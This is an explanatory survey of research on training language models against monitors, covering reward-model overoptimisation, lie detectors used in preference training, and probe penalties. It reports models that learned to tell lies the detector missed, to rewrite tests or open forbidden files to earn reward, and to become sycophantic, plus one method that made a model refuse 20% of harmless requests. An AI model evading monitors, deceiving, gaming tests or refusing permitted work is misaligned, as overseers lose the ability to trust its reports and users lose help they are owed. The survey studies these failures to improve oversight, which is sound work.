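A detector that has fallen to chance may therefore mean that the model now behaves like its examples, or that the model has found something the detector misses. Which is more likely depends on how good the detector is. If it sees equal numbers of examples from two sources, the best accuracy that any detector could reach is

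best accuracy = ½ + ½ · TV

where TV, the total variation distance, is the largest gap between the two sources in how often they produce any particular kind of output. Suppose a discriminator compares a model's code with honest demonstrations and is right 52% of the time. If no detector could do better, the gap is at most 4 percentage points. The model then cheats in at most 4% of its answers, provided that the cheating is visible in what the discriminator reads. But if a better detector might exist, 52% shows only that the gap is *at least* 4 points. The model could be cheating every time.

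One way to find out is to train a new detector, preferably larger or of a different design, on the model's current outputs. If the new detector easily distinguishes the model's work from the demonstrations, the old one was at chance because it was too weak. If several strong new detectors also fail, conformity becomes the more likely explanation.

This check is easy to run on a discriminator because the researchers know which samples came from the generator. Running it on a misconduct monitor requires first finding out which answers are dishonest. The reference data also matter, because a model that perfectly matches demonstrations containing some cheating will cheat at the same rate.

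### Moving and frozen judges for language models

*Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (Chi, Wu and colleagues, 2025) compared a judge that keeps learning with a frozen one. The researchers wanted small open models (the students) to imitate GPT-5-Chat (the teacher), but could see only the teacher's answers. After a warm-up, a discriminator scored each student's answers on whether they looked like the teacher's, and the researchers used the scores to train the student by reinforcement learning. In the frozen version, they trained the discriminator on the warmed-up student's answers and then stopped updating it. After about 300 steps, the student was exploiting it with answers of up to 1,300 tokens (words or pieces of words), far longer than the teacher's. With a discriminator that kept learning, training stayed stable for thousands of steps.

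*Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (2026) gives a formula that explains the difference. The best possible discriminator for this kind of training rewards an answer y to a prompt x with

r(x, y) = log [ p_teacher(y | x) / p_student(y | x) ] + c(x)

where c(x) is the same for all answers to a prompt and so doesn't affect which one training favours. If the teacher gives an answer 10% of the time and the student 2%, the first term is log 5, or 1.6. It falls to zero when the student also reaches 10%, and to −1.4 if the student goes on to 40%. A frozen judge keeps paying 1.6 throughout, so the student has no reason to stop at 10%.

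Chi and colleagues' largest student, with 14 billion parameters, scored 52.1 on their main test, compared with 51.7 for its teacher and 50.6 for the same model after ordinary training on the teacher's answers. GPT-4o assigned these scores, and the researchers chose the version of each student that GPT-4o scored highest among those with answers of acceptable length. In a separate toy experiment, the student learned only the parts of the teacher's distribution that it could reach, so a student can match its teacher only partially even when the judge changes during training.

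Other researchers add a discriminator to the task reward. *Generative Adversarial Post-Training Mitigates Reward Hacking in Live Human-AI Music Interaction* (2025) does this for a model that plays chords along with a musician. Chords that earn a high task score by an unrealistic shortcut lose reward because they don't sound like the training data. But constant updates to the discriminator keep changing the reward, which makes training less stable. In *Right in the Right Way* (2026), a verifier first checks whether an answer is correct, and a discriminator then compares correct answers with human ones. The paper lists cycling between modes and forgetting by the discriminator as common failures, and counters them by also training the discriminator on answers from earlier steps.

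### Over-optimising a frozen reward model

A reward model is usually a frozen judge. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how far a policy can be optimised against such a judge before its answers get worse. Collecting enough human judgements for this would have been too expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters as the ground truth. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers by marking the one with the higher score. The researchers trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on those labels, then optimised against each proxy and tracked the gold score.

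They optimised in two ways. Best-of-n sampling leaves the policy unchanged, draws n answers to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Reinforcement learning trains the policy on the proxy score. In both cases the proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the original policy, the gain R in gold score closely followed these curves:

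best-of-n: R = d(α − β·d)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β·log d)

The constant α describes the early gains and β how quickly the proxy leads the policy astray. For best-of-n, the KL divergence depends only on n:

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

With 1,000 samples, log n is 6.91, so the KL divergence is 5.91 and d is 2.43. If α is 1 and β is 0.2, which are invented values, the gain is 2.43 × (1 − 0.2 × 2.43) = 1.25. The table repeats the calculation for other sample sizes, and for a more reliable judge with a β of 0.1:

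| Samples (n) | KL | d | Gain if β = 0.2 | Gain if β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.18 | 0.90 | 1.04 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 1.90 | 1.18 | 1.54 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 1.25 | 1.84 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 1.16 | 2.16 |

The gain is largest at d = α/2β. For the weaker judge, this is d = 2.5, which corresponds to choosing from about 1,400 answers, so choosing from 60,000 gives a worse result than choosing from 1,000. For the better judge, the gain is still growing at 60,000. Gao and colleagues found that β fell smoothly as the judge got larger. For reinforcement learning, α hardly changed with the judge's size, so a larger judge helped almost entirely because the gain peaked later and higher.

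Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using results for up to 1,000 samples, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula can't be right very close to the starting point, where its slope is infinite.

One of their examples shows how selecting for a judge's score can select for its errors. The prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Out of ten answers, a proxy with 12 million parameters gave the highest score to a sponge. Out of 100, it gave the highest score to a rambling sentence about a tornado, which had a much higher proxy score than the sponge and a much lower gold score. Single prompts don't follow the curve closely, however. The answer with the highest proxy score out of 30,000, about a pothole, had a slightly higher gold score than the sponge.

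Random error in the judge can't explain the decline. Suppose the proxy score equals the true quality plus independent noise, both with a normal distribution. For an answer whose proxy score is s above average, the expected true quality is above average by

s · Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(noise))

If the two variances are equal, half of the apparent improvement is real and the other half is noise, so selecting harder still raises quality. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute most of the decline to answers unlike any in the proxy's training data. For example, longer answers may have been better in that data, so the proxy keeps rewarding length even when more length no longer improves the answer. They didn't expect their models to be able to manipulate a judge on purpose, and warned that the curves might not hold for models that can.

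They also tested the KL penalty. It made training settle earlier, but the gold score at any given distance from the original policy was no better than without the penalty, so it worked like stopping training early. They cautioned that this result may depend on their training settings.

The same curve also appeared in methods that have no separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied policies that learn directly from pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The reinforcement learning formula fitted their GPT-4-judged win rates with half the error of a quadratic curve.

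A reward model can always give a better answer a higher score, but a misconduct monitor that only flags or passes an answer gives the policy no further incentive to change once the answer passes. The reward-model curves are therefore evidence that optimisation finds a frozen judge's errors, but they don't predict how much training a particular monitor can withstand.

### How much optimisation the data can support

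Gao and colleagues found that more preference data helped, but couldn't describe the effect with a clean formula. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived one by treating the problem as choosing among answers whose true rewards vary normally with standard deviation σ. With M comparisons in the training data and a KL budget of K, the gain is at most

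σ · √( 2 · min{ K, log(1 + 2pM) } )

where p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The reasoning behind the second term is simple. M comparisons can involve at most 2M answers, and the data contain no information about any others. The best of N normally distributed values is typically about σ√(2 log N) above average, so the gain can grow only with the square root of the logarithm of M.

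The KL budget should therefore grow with log M, where M is the number of comparisons. With 100 times as many comparisons, the budget should rise by only 4.6 units. Doubling the maximum gain takes roughly M⁴ comparisons instead of M.

Aouad and colleagues tested the prediction with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For their smallest proxy, a curve in √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in the best gold score, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. A curve in log M explained 99.0%, so the experiment supports slow growth more clearly than the exact formula. The researchers chose or reweighted existing answers and didn't train a policy.

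### Several judges at once

A policy that exploits one reward model's mistakes may still score poorly with another. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) compared three ways to combine several reward models. The first took their average score, the second took the lowest score, and the third lowered the average when the scores differed. With best-of-n sampling, the second and third methods showed no over-optimisation. The plain average still led to over-optimisation when a quarter of the training labels were wrong, since one badly mistaken model can pull it up. With reinforcement learning, the second and third methods reduced over-optimisation, but eliminated it only when combined with a small KL penalty.

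Running several large models takes a lot of compute. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) instead used one network with three separate output layers and reached about the same gold scores as with three full models.

An ensemble of judges helps only to the extent that its members make different mistakes. If three judges each miss 10% of bad answers, all three will miss a given bad answer 0.1% of the time if their errors are independent, but 10% of the time if they miss the same answers. Security research gives reason to expect that judges will share many mistakes, since the attacks that Biggio et al. and Carlini and Wagner prepared on substitute classifiers also fooled the real ones.

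### Retraining the reward model

Many developers collect new preferences on the latest policy's answers, retrain the reward model and continue. Gao and colleagues worked out what their formula would predict for this. If k rounds each cover a distance of d/k, and α and β stay the same, the total gain is

R = d(α − β·log d + β·log k)

Retraining therefore adds β·d·log k. Four rounds add 1.39β·d, and sixteen rounds add only twice as much.

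In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds of RLHF on a policy with 410 million parameters, using proxy reward models with 70 and 160 million and a gold reward model with 7 billion. In the first round, the gold score became negative once the policy had moved far enough from its starting point. By the fourth round, the gold score stayed positive at similar distances under every retraining method that restarted the policy each round. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and a little over-optimisation remained after the fourth.

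Training each new reward model on the preferences from all rounds worked best, clearly better than using only the newest preferences. Averaging the reward models from successive rounds gave no clear benefit with the smaller models. With the larger ones, averaging or taking the lowest score did almost as well as pooling the data.

Policies also did best when each round restarted from the original model. When a policy instead continued from where the previous round had left it, it didn't recover from earlier over-optimisation. Its average gold score stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth rounds, even though the reward model was new. Wolf and colleagues attribute this to the policy's answers becoming less varied. Reinforcement learning can reinforce only answers the policy still produces, so a better judge may not help a policy that has stopped producing good ones.

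In every round, the gold model correctly labeled the policy's newest answers. Real developers rely on people for these labels, and FAR.AI warns that a model may exploit a judge faster than people can correct the judge, or may learn to fool the people too.

### Larger judges and larger policies

Gao and colleagues found that gold scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence for policies of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, although a larger policy might be expected to find a judge's flaws sooner. The gap between proxy and gold scores was also about the same for both sizes.

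Newer results are mixed. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which studied models that handle both images and text, found less exploitation in larger models. But the largest, with 32 billion parameters, still had a reward-hacking rate of 11.9% with the better of two reward designs. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained models on medical questions, with GPT-4o-mini checking their answers against lists of criteria. A panel of three much stronger models then checked GPT-4o-mini's verdicts. Larger trained models earned more reward from the panel, but the panel rejected a similar share of the criteria that GPT-4o-mini newly credited during training for larger and smaller models. The harm was small in this case, as the final version of a model earned less than 2% less reward from the panel than the best version.

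*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) is the most detailed study of scale. Its judges were language models that compared two short stories, with a 32-billion-parameter model as the gold standard. The gold ratings work like chess ratings, based on wins in pairwise comparisons. Training against a larger judge produced a better policy, even when the judge was larger than the policy. A 4-billion-parameter policy reached a peak gold rating of 1,488 with a judge of its own size and 1,719 with a 14-billion-parameter judge.

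Some judges wrote out their reasoning before giving a verdict, while others answered at once. The reasoning judges agreed with the gold model more often on a fixed set of human-written stories, but in seven of eight matched comparisons, the policy reached a higher peak when trained with a judge that answered at once. With reasoning judges, larger policies peaked earlier, the 8-billion-parameter one at about step 130 and the 4-billion one at about step 320. The two smaller policies were at their best near the end of the run, at about step 460. The larger policies may have found the judge's weaknesses sooner, but the experiment didn't test that explanation.

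Training a judge for longer could make it less useful for training a policy. One reasoning judge's accuracy rose from 79.2% after 250 training steps to 82.3% after 300, yet the earlier version trained the better policy. A developer who chooses a judge by its accuracy on a fixed test may therefore choose the wrong one for training, as a mail provider might have done with Lowd and Meek's two spam filters.

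The gold model limits what we can conclude from these rankings. It answered without reasoning and came from the same model family as the judges, so its ratings may be biased towards policies trained by judges like itself. When Raychev and colleagues had a different model compare 80 pairs of stories, it chose only 42 of the stories from policies trained by judges that answered without reasoning. Policies could also get high ratings despite a form of mode collapse. In one run with such a judge, 94% of the stories from the policy's highest-rated version began with the same line.

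## A lie detector inside preference training

Cundy and Gleave tested the effect of adding a misconduct monitor to ordinary preference training. They used a lie detector to help decide which answers counted as better, trained models on those judgments, and measured how often the models lied.

Developers might adopt a scheme like this to save money. Careful labellers check an answer against the facts and prefer the truth, but they are expensive. Cheaper labellers don't check, and in this setting they prefer a lie as long as they don't notice it. The detector screens every answer and sends those it flags to the careful labellers, who nearly always reject the lies. The rest go to the cheaper labellers. The experiment used a formula in place of both kinds of labeller.

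### Paired replies and a probe

Cundy and Gleave used language models to generate DolusChat, a dataset of about 65,000 examples. Each contains background facts, a question and two replies, one truthful and one that the facts directly contradict. In one example, an app has recommended unsuitable content to children because of a faulty filter, and the company's finance chief asks whether anything unusual has happened. The truthful reply reports the incident, while the deceptive one denies it and mentions that use of the app is up 12%.

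The detector is a logistic regression, the same kind of model as Lowd and Meek's maximum entropy spam filter, but it adds up weighted activations instead of weighted words. The activations come from the middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct at the end of a reply. Cundy and Gleave used 5% of the examples to build the detector, 5% for the final tests and 90% for preference training.

An undetected lie was worth 2 points, a truthful reply 1 and a detected lie −1. The simulated labeller preferred the lie in a pair with probability

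P(lie preferred) = exp(R_lie) / (exp(R_lie) + exp(R_truth))

An undetected lie therefore beats the truth 73% of the time. The formula gives 12% for a detected lie, but the figure in the paper is 5%, which would fit a gap of three points instead of two.

### Why undetected lying still pays

The most that any reply can earn is 2 points, and only an undetected lie earns it. The detector therefore doesn't remove the incentive to lie, but makes it depend on not getting caught. If the detector catches a share t of lies, a policy that lies without any skill at evasion earns on average

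2(1 − t) − t = 2 − 3t

This is more than the 1 point for honesty only if t is below one third. With a true positive rate of 70%, the average lie earns −0.1. A policy that can't predict which lies the detector will miss therefore earns more on average by being honest. If a policy still lies most of the time, it has probably learned to predict which lies will be missed.

The same arithmetic shows why the scheme is tempting. Suppose 10% of 120,000 replies are lies, and a detector built from 300 known lies catches 80% of all the lies with a false positive rate of 5%. Finding the 300 lies takes about 3,000 careful labels, and reviewing the flagged replies takes another 15,000. If the developer spent those 18,000 labels on random checks, they would catch only 15% of the lies, and the average reward for a lie would be 1.55, more than for the truth. With the detector, the average reward for a lie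 is −0.4, provided that the policy doesn't learn to evade it.

### Honest and deceptive outcomes

Cundy and Gleave first trained the model to imitate the preferred replies, then trained it further with either group relative policy optimization (GRPO) or direct preference optimization (DPO). GRPO is a policy-gradient method that samples eight replies to each question and compares each one's reward-model score with the group's average. It is on-policy because the model learns from replies it has just generated. DPO is off-policy because it trains the model to favour the winning reply in each stored pair, and the model generates nothing during training. GPT-4o then judged whether the trained models' replies to new questions were deceptive, and it agreed with people's judgments 91% of the time.

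With on-policy training, policies were mostly honest when the detector's true positive rate was high, but lied in over 85% of replies once it fell below roughly 70% to 75%. In an appendix, the switch is nearer 60% for the standard reward model and 75% for a stronger one. Both figures are far above one third, and nearly all the lies got past the detector used in training, so the lying policies had learned to evade it.

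Lowering the detector's false positive rate from 1% to 0.1% cut its true positive rate from about 91% to about 68%. A developer who tightened the threshold slightly to save on reviews could therefore train a deceptive model instead of an honest one.

Off-policy training produced deception rates below 25% at realistic true positive rates, and they rose gradually as the detector got worse. By the paper's figures, a policy that lied exactly as often as the labels favoured lies would lie 5% of the time with a perfect detector, about 25% at a true positive rate of 70%, and 73% with a useless detector. The off-policy results were much closer to these rates than the on-policy results were, which suggests that the off-policy models learned how often lies were labelled as preferred, but not which ones.

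The KL penalty mattered most near the switch. At a true positive rate of about 70%, a high penalty brought on-policy deception close to zero, but when the penalty weight β was below 0.05, about 90% of replies were undetected lies. The reference model was honest, so the penalty also discouraged dishonesty. At a true positive rate of about 90%, β made much less difference, and in off-policy training it made almost none. Very weak penalties also led to something like mode collapse. With β at 0.001, every reply followed a template that began "[Responding with caution] Initial reports suggest".

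### How the lies got through

Cundy and Gleave examined one question closely. A virtual museum displays a company's environmental achievements, which the museum's AI has made up, and a visitor asks whether anyone has verified them independently. The detector gave these probabilities that a reply was a lie:

| Reply | Probability |
|---|---|
| Truthful reply from the dataset | 0.00000002 |
| Deceptive reply from the dataset | 0.99999 |
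| The same claim in casual English, Russian or rhyme | over 0.999 |
| A lie that the researchers wrote with words typical of truthful replies | 0.07 |
| An evasive lie from a trained policy | 0.0006 |
| A direct lie from the same policy | 0.12 |

The detector recognised lies in forms it had never seen, so it wasn't just matching phrases. But the researchers could lower its score by adding words such as "unfortunately", just as spammers added words common in legitimate email to their advertisements. During on-policy training, the model also learned its own ways to disguise lies, such as saying that the achievements it described came from verified company reports and needed no further checking.

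The last two lies in the table would pass easily at a threshold of 0.999, which corresponds to a true positive rate of about 80%. They still score thousands of times higher than the truthful reply. Cundy and Gleave saw the same pattern when they compared three policies on 100 questions:

| Training | Detector's true positive rate | Replies that were lies | Detector scores of all replies |
|---|---|---|---|
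| On-policy | 95% | 8% | Similar to truthful replies in the dataset |
| On-policy | 57% | 93% | Mostly below the threshold, but often far above truthful replies |
| Off-policy | 82% | 15% | Raised, although most replies were truthful |

A lower threshold would have caught many of the second policy's lies, probably because training gives no extra reward for making a lie look more honest than it needs to look to pass. It would also have raised more false alarms. For the third policy, a lower threshold would mostly have flagged truthful replies.

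### Why the two methods differed

Cundy and Gleave attribute the difference mainly to exploration. An on-policy learner tries eight replies to the same question and gets a score for each, so it can find out which lies fool the detector. An off-policy learner sees only one pair of replies and can't easily separate the wording that fooled the detector from everything else in the example.

They also suggest why a good detector led to honesty even though undetected lies still earned the most. Undetected lies become rare as the detector's true positive rate rises, so the reward model has few examples to learn from. The stronger reward model recognised about 55% of undetected lies when the detector caught 70% of all lies, and about 35% when the detector caught 88%. Over the same range, the policy's deception rate fell from about 90% to about 25%, which Cundy and Gleave thought was too large a drop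 for this to be the only explanation. With the same detector, the stronger reward model generally led to more deception, so a detector that is good enough today may not be once reward models improve.

Models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters showed no clear trend with size. Lies are slightly easier to detect from the activations of larger models, but these models may also need fewer examples to learn to evade the detector.

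False positives did little harm in the main experiment because a careful labeller corrected them. A variant penalised flagged replies without review, which saved 48,600 careful labels in one calculation. Its results were similar to the main experiment's at true positive rates up to about 90%. Above that, deception rose again, probably because the detector flagged so many truthful replies that the reward model learned about the detector itself as well as about lying. Cundy and Gleave call this result preliminary.

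### Recommendations and limits

Their advice to developers who train with a lie detector is to:

- use one that catches more than 90% of lies in the relevant kind of data;
- prefer off-policy training;
- keep a strong KL penalty towards a trusted, honest model;
- check for evasion with a held-out monitor.

Training off-policy and keeping a large KL penalty may be hard in practice, because on-policy methods usually produce better models and developers of reasoning models have been using smaller and smaller KL penalties. *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (2025) gives some support for off-policy training, though it studied toxicity rather than lying. Off-policy training with probes reduced toxic output by 35% to 40%. Training with an ordinary text classifier reduced it further, but held-out probes detected toxicity better after training with probes than after training with the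 classifier.

The evidence for all four comes from one dataset, with test questions of the same kind as the training questions. The simulated labellers cared only about truth and detection, so the experiment couldn't show whether honest replies became more or less useful. The models had at most 8 billion parameters, and their makers had already trained them to be honest. Even so, the original 8-billion-parameter model lied in 22% of its replies, typically when, in the background facts, someone was forcing it to lie or when the lie was trivial.

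For the labelling and the main results, the detector read the original model's activations rather than the trained policy's, so the policy could evade it only by changing its words. If a monitor reads the activations of the policy in training, the policy might also learn to represent lies differently while using the same words.

### Probe penalties for sycophancy

Papadatos and Freedman (2024), in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, had earlier obtained a positive result with a probe inside the reward model. Sycophancy means telling users what they want to hear, and reward models often favour it because human raters do. The researchers trained the probe on examples of sycophantic and other replies, and subtracted its score S from the ordinary reward R:

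R̂ = R − λ·S

They chose λ so that the penalty varied about three-quarters as much as the reward across replies to the same request.

A language model then wrote up to 32 comments on each of 300 poems. The user claimed to like the poem in some requests, claimed to dislike it in others, and gave no opinion in the rest. The researchers picked the comment with the highest reward, and GPT-4 judged which comments were more positive. Under the ordinary reward, choosing from more comments made the tone depend more on the user's opinion, whereas with the penalty the tone depended less on it. GPT-4 judged the text and not the probe's scores, so this is evidence of better behavior. But the researchers only selected among finished comments and didn't train a policy. The probe also faced little pressure, because choosing the best of 32 corresponds to a KL divergence of only about 2.5 by the formula Gao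 and colleagues used.

In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) trained a policy on a similar problem, using a probe on the policy's activations. A 4-billion-parameter model answered medical questions in which the patient suggested a diagnosis that was wrong half the time. It earned 1 point for agreeing with a physician's answer and half a point for agreeing with a mistaken patient. A simple probe penalty didn't reduce sycophancy. The researchers then lowered the probe's threshold, used easier questions and discarded flagged answers instead of penalising them. Sycophancy fell by 22 percentage points, to the level of a model trained without the half-point reward, and accuracy fell by about one percentage point.

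A probe on individual replies can't help if the replies show nothing to detect. In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied preference data that made models more sycophantic, although a language model judged fewer than 1% of the replies sycophantic. Changing the reward according to a probe's scores gave no better trade-off than training less. They got better results by penalizing how strongly the model's preference between two replies depended on its internal representation of sycophancy. This kept sycophancy near its original level while the model still gained the other benefits of training.

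### Did conduct improve?

Several experiments from 2026 measured conduct separately from the monitor's score, and most of them found real improvement.

In Wu and Tang (2026), *From Rebound to Remedy*, models could earn full marks on coding problems by rewriting the tests. Wu and Tang looked for a direction in the network that represents shortcuts by comparing activations on pairs of sentences unrelated to coding, one about taking a shortcut and one about doing the job properly. They then reduced the reward for answers that scored high in that direction. One model's cheating rate fell from 99.9% to 24.9%. Its success rate on problems where it couldn't alter the tests rose from 1.2% to 12.0%, compared with 15.2% for a model that never had the chance to cheat.

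Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI*, built a monitor before their 20-billion-parameter model had learned to cheat. They fed the model invented examples of cheating written by another model, trained the monitor on the resulting activations and froze it. When they used the monitor's flags to reduce rewards, cheating stayed near zero for 720 training steps in all three runs. The model also solved more held-out problems honestly than it did before training or when trained without the monitor. A plain linear probe worked about as well as the monitor.

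Fel and colleagues gave a model puzzles in which it had to combine given numbers to reach a target. They gave it a range instead of the exact target, but the target was always the lowest number in the range, so the model could learn this pattern and solve the puzzles honestly. They also told it not to open a file that contained the target. Ordinary training raised the share of attempts in which the model opened the file from about 15% to 100% within ten updates, and honest solutions disappeared. With penalties based on a probe or a similar internal measure, the model almost stopped opening the file, and honest solutions reached 96% to 98%. The effect carried over to chess puzzles that weren't part of the training. On these, the untrained model opened the forbidden file 30% of the time and solved 26% of puzzles honestly, while models trained with the penalties opened it at most 0.4% of the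 time and solved 48% to 71% honestly.

These experiments used on-policy training, which was the riskier kind in Cundy and Gleave's results. But honest work could earn full marks in these experiments, whereas in Cundy and Gleave's an undetected lie always earned more than the truth.

Both groups also tried sending gradients through the monitor, so that training directly adjusted the activations it measured. In Fel and colleagues' puzzles, this suppressed cheating too, but the original probe's accuracy on known examples fell from 98% to 57%, close to chance. When the probe affected only the reward, its accuracy stayed at 87% to 90%. A newly trained probe reached 97% or more in every case, so the information was still in the activations but had moved. Ustaomeroglu and Qu likewise found that known cheats no longer set off their monitor after such training.

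A model can also improve on the target measure while getting worse on another. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) describes a method that repeatedly refits the probe during training, much as a discriminator keeps learning. When Fel and colleagues applied it to harmful requests, it cut one model's harmfulness score from 0.70 to 0.16. Their own method, which took its reward from a frozen copy of the original model, cut the score to 0.01. But the model trained with their method also refused 20% of harmless requests, up from 2%, so some of its apparent gain was excessive caution.

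Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) checked for a similar side effect in *Features as Rewards*. They rewarded a 12-billion-parameter model for correcting or withdrawing false claims, and probes on a frozen copy of the model scored the corrections. The complete system made 58% fewer false claims. Ten of those percentage points came from the model making fewer errors, and the rest came from probes flagging doubtful claims for it to correct as it answered. The trained model made about 63 factual claims per answer, the same as before, so the improvement didn't come from making fewer claims. Gemini 2.5 Pro supplied both the labels for the probes and the final verdicts, so any systematic errors it makes could affect both.

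The clearest failures come from Wong and colleagues' coding experiments, where a model could again pass by replacing the tests. Most runs still ended in cheating when training used simple penalties from a probe or a language-model judge. The researchers then simulated monitors by randomly flipping some of the true labels. Simulated monitors with 70% and 90% accuracy prevented cheating as well as or better than real monitors that were at least as accurate before training. Real monitors' errors follow patterns that a policy can learn to exploit during training. Random errors have no such pattern, so the policy's expected penalty for cheating is the same as if it had no skill at evasion.

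A detector's accuracy before training can therefore be a poor guide to its accuracy during training. In another of Wong and colleagues' tests, a model wrote biographies and received more reward for including more facts, which encouraged it to invent some. The probe caught 68% of the inventions in its own training data but only about 30% of those the model produced during training, and even the improved version of the penalty reduced invention by only 9 points. Cundy and Gleave also measured true positive rates on lies from the dataset, so a detector that meets the 90% rate they recommend may catch far fewer of the lies a model learns to tell.

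## How reinforcement learning differs from an attacker's search

Wong and colleagues' models learned to get past a probe, much as a spammer with a good word list can get past a filter. The models learned this through a different kind of search, though, and the differences affect how often a policy learns to evade a monitor at all.

Attackers can use reinforcement learning too, so the algorithm isn't the difference. Anderson and colleagues used it to attack a malware classifier, and on the podcast AXRP, Adam Gleave described using it to attack policies that played simulated games such as football and sumo wrestling. He and his colleagues froze these policies and trained opponents solely to beat them. One goalkeeper learned to fall over and wriggle on the ground, which made the kicker fail to kick the ball. A goalkeeper that moved at random looked much the same but didn't have this effect.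 The opponents trained for at most 20 million time steps, compared with 500 million to 2 billion for the policies they beat.

That goalkeeper was an attacker because it was rewarded only for beating one particular kicker. A developer who trains a model against a monitor mostly rewards something else, such as working code, and subtracts a penalty when the monitor flags the output.

### The two searches side by side

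| | Attacker's search | Training a policy against a monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Aim beforehand | To sell something, run malware or change a label | None needed; the model has habits, and the reward selects among them |
| Feedback | A verdict, a score or sometimes the detector's gradient | One number per response, mixing task reward and penalty |
| Number of tries | Whatever money, accounts and patience allow | Whatever the developer samples |
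| Where a success is kept | In one message, file or image | In the weights, which produce every later response |
| Who sets the terms of the search | The attacker | The developer |

Unlike a spammer, a language model at the start of training usually has no stake in getting past a monitor. It cheats on some of its tasks because earlier training left it likely to. A penalty can make it cheat less often without the model resisting the change, unless it has already acquired a goal that cheating serves.

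The feedback also doesn't always show what went wrong. A response that fails its tests and one that passes them but gets flagged may both earn 0, and the update then treats them alike. But training provides a lot of feedback. Spammers have to limit their test messages because a flag can get their account closed, whereas a training run continues after a flag. *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas* (Zhong, 2026) describes a toy project in which a 2-billion-parameter model sampled 16 responses to each of four prompts at every step. That comes to 38,400 responses over 600 steps, and a monitor used as a reward in such a run would score all of them.

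Because a policy's weights store what it learns, a disguise learned in training can reappear on tasks outside training and after deployment, when the monitor may no longer be running. Honest behavior can persist in the same way. If a mail provider switches off its filter, the spam comes back at once, whereas a policy that has really learned to work honestly may keep doing so without the monitor.

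The last row has no parallel in security. A mail provider decides how its filter learns, but not how fast spammers learn or what they practise on. An AI developer decides how fast the model learns and what it practises on. The learning rate sets how far each update moves the policy, and the choice of tasks determines whether cheating is possible, since a model can't learn to rewrite tests that it has no permission to edit. Gleave told AXRP that he had some sympathy for the frozen models he attacked, because anyone who kept playing chess against a person with amnesia would eventually find a move that reliably made them do something stupid. A frozen monitor has the same weakness, but the developer can undo what the model has learned by restoring a copy saved before a bad habit appeared. It is hard to know when to do this, because the monitor doesn't flag successful evasion.

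### What the policy gradient needs from the monitor

Let π_θ(y) be the probability that a policy with parameters θ gives the response y, R(y) the task reward, m(y) the monitor's score, and λ the penalty for each unit of that score. For a single prompt, the quantity to maximise is

J(θ) = Σ π_θ(y) · [R(y) − λ·m(y)]

where the sum runs over all possible responses. Suppose for now that the monitor reads only the text. A change in θ then alters how likely each response is, but not what it earns, so only the probabilities need differentiating:

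∇J = Σ ∇π_θ(y) · [R(y) − λ·m(y)]

Nobody can calculate this sum, because there are far too many possible responses. But the gradient of a logarithm is ∇ log π = ∇π / π, so ∇π_θ(y) equals π_θ(y) · ∇ log π_θ(y). Substituting this turns the sum into an average over the responses that the policy itself produces:

∇J = E[ (R(y) − λ·m(y)) · ∇ log π_θ(y) ]

Trainers can estimate an average by sampling. They draw n responses and calculate

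∇J ≈ (1/n) · Σ (R(yᵢ) − λ·m(yᵢ) − b) · ∇ log π_θ(yᵢ)

where b is a baseline, usually an average score. Subtracting a constant doesn't change the expected result, because probabilities always add up to one and ∇ log π therefore averages zero. A KL penalty fits into the same formula if trainers also subtract β · log(π_θ(y) / π₀(y)) from each response's score.

The calculation uses only n numbers from the monitor, one for each sampled response. Trainers don't need the monitor's parameters or gradient, so it could be a probe, another language model or a person with a checklist. The only gradient in the formula is the policy's, which gives the direction to change θ to make a particular response more likely. That gradient contains no information about how to make a response look less suspicious, whereas an attacker can use an image classifier's gradient to work out how to alter a picture so that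 the classifier gets it wrong.

Suppose a trainer samples four answers to a coding problem. Three are honest and score 0.6 each, and one is a cheat that scores 0 after the penalty. The average is 0.45, so the update raises the probability of each honest answer with a weight of 0.15 and lowers the probability of the cheat with a weight of 0.45. The update is based only on these four answers, so it carries no information about whether another wording of the cheat would have passed.

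The probability of that other wording may still change, because all responses share the same parameters. If the model produces flagged and unflagged cheats through much the same internal computation, penalising the flagged ones makes both rarer. If the flagged ones differ mainly in how they are worded, the penalty mostly changes the wording. The formula alone can't predict which will happen, because that depends on how the network represents cheating and on which responses are sampled.

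### Sending the gradient through a probe

A probe on the policy's own activations complicates this, since the activations depend on θ. If h_θ(y) stands for the activations on response y, the full gradient has a second term:

∇J = E[ (R(y) − λ·m(h_θ(y))) · ∇ log π_θ(y) ] − λ · E[ ∇_θ m(h_θ(y)) ]

Trainers who use the probe's score only as a reward leave out the second term. With the first term alone, training can only favour texts that score low over texts that score high. If the policy writes the same answer twice in one batch, the activations and the score are the same both times, so training can't favour either copy. The network's internal representations may still drift as a side effect.

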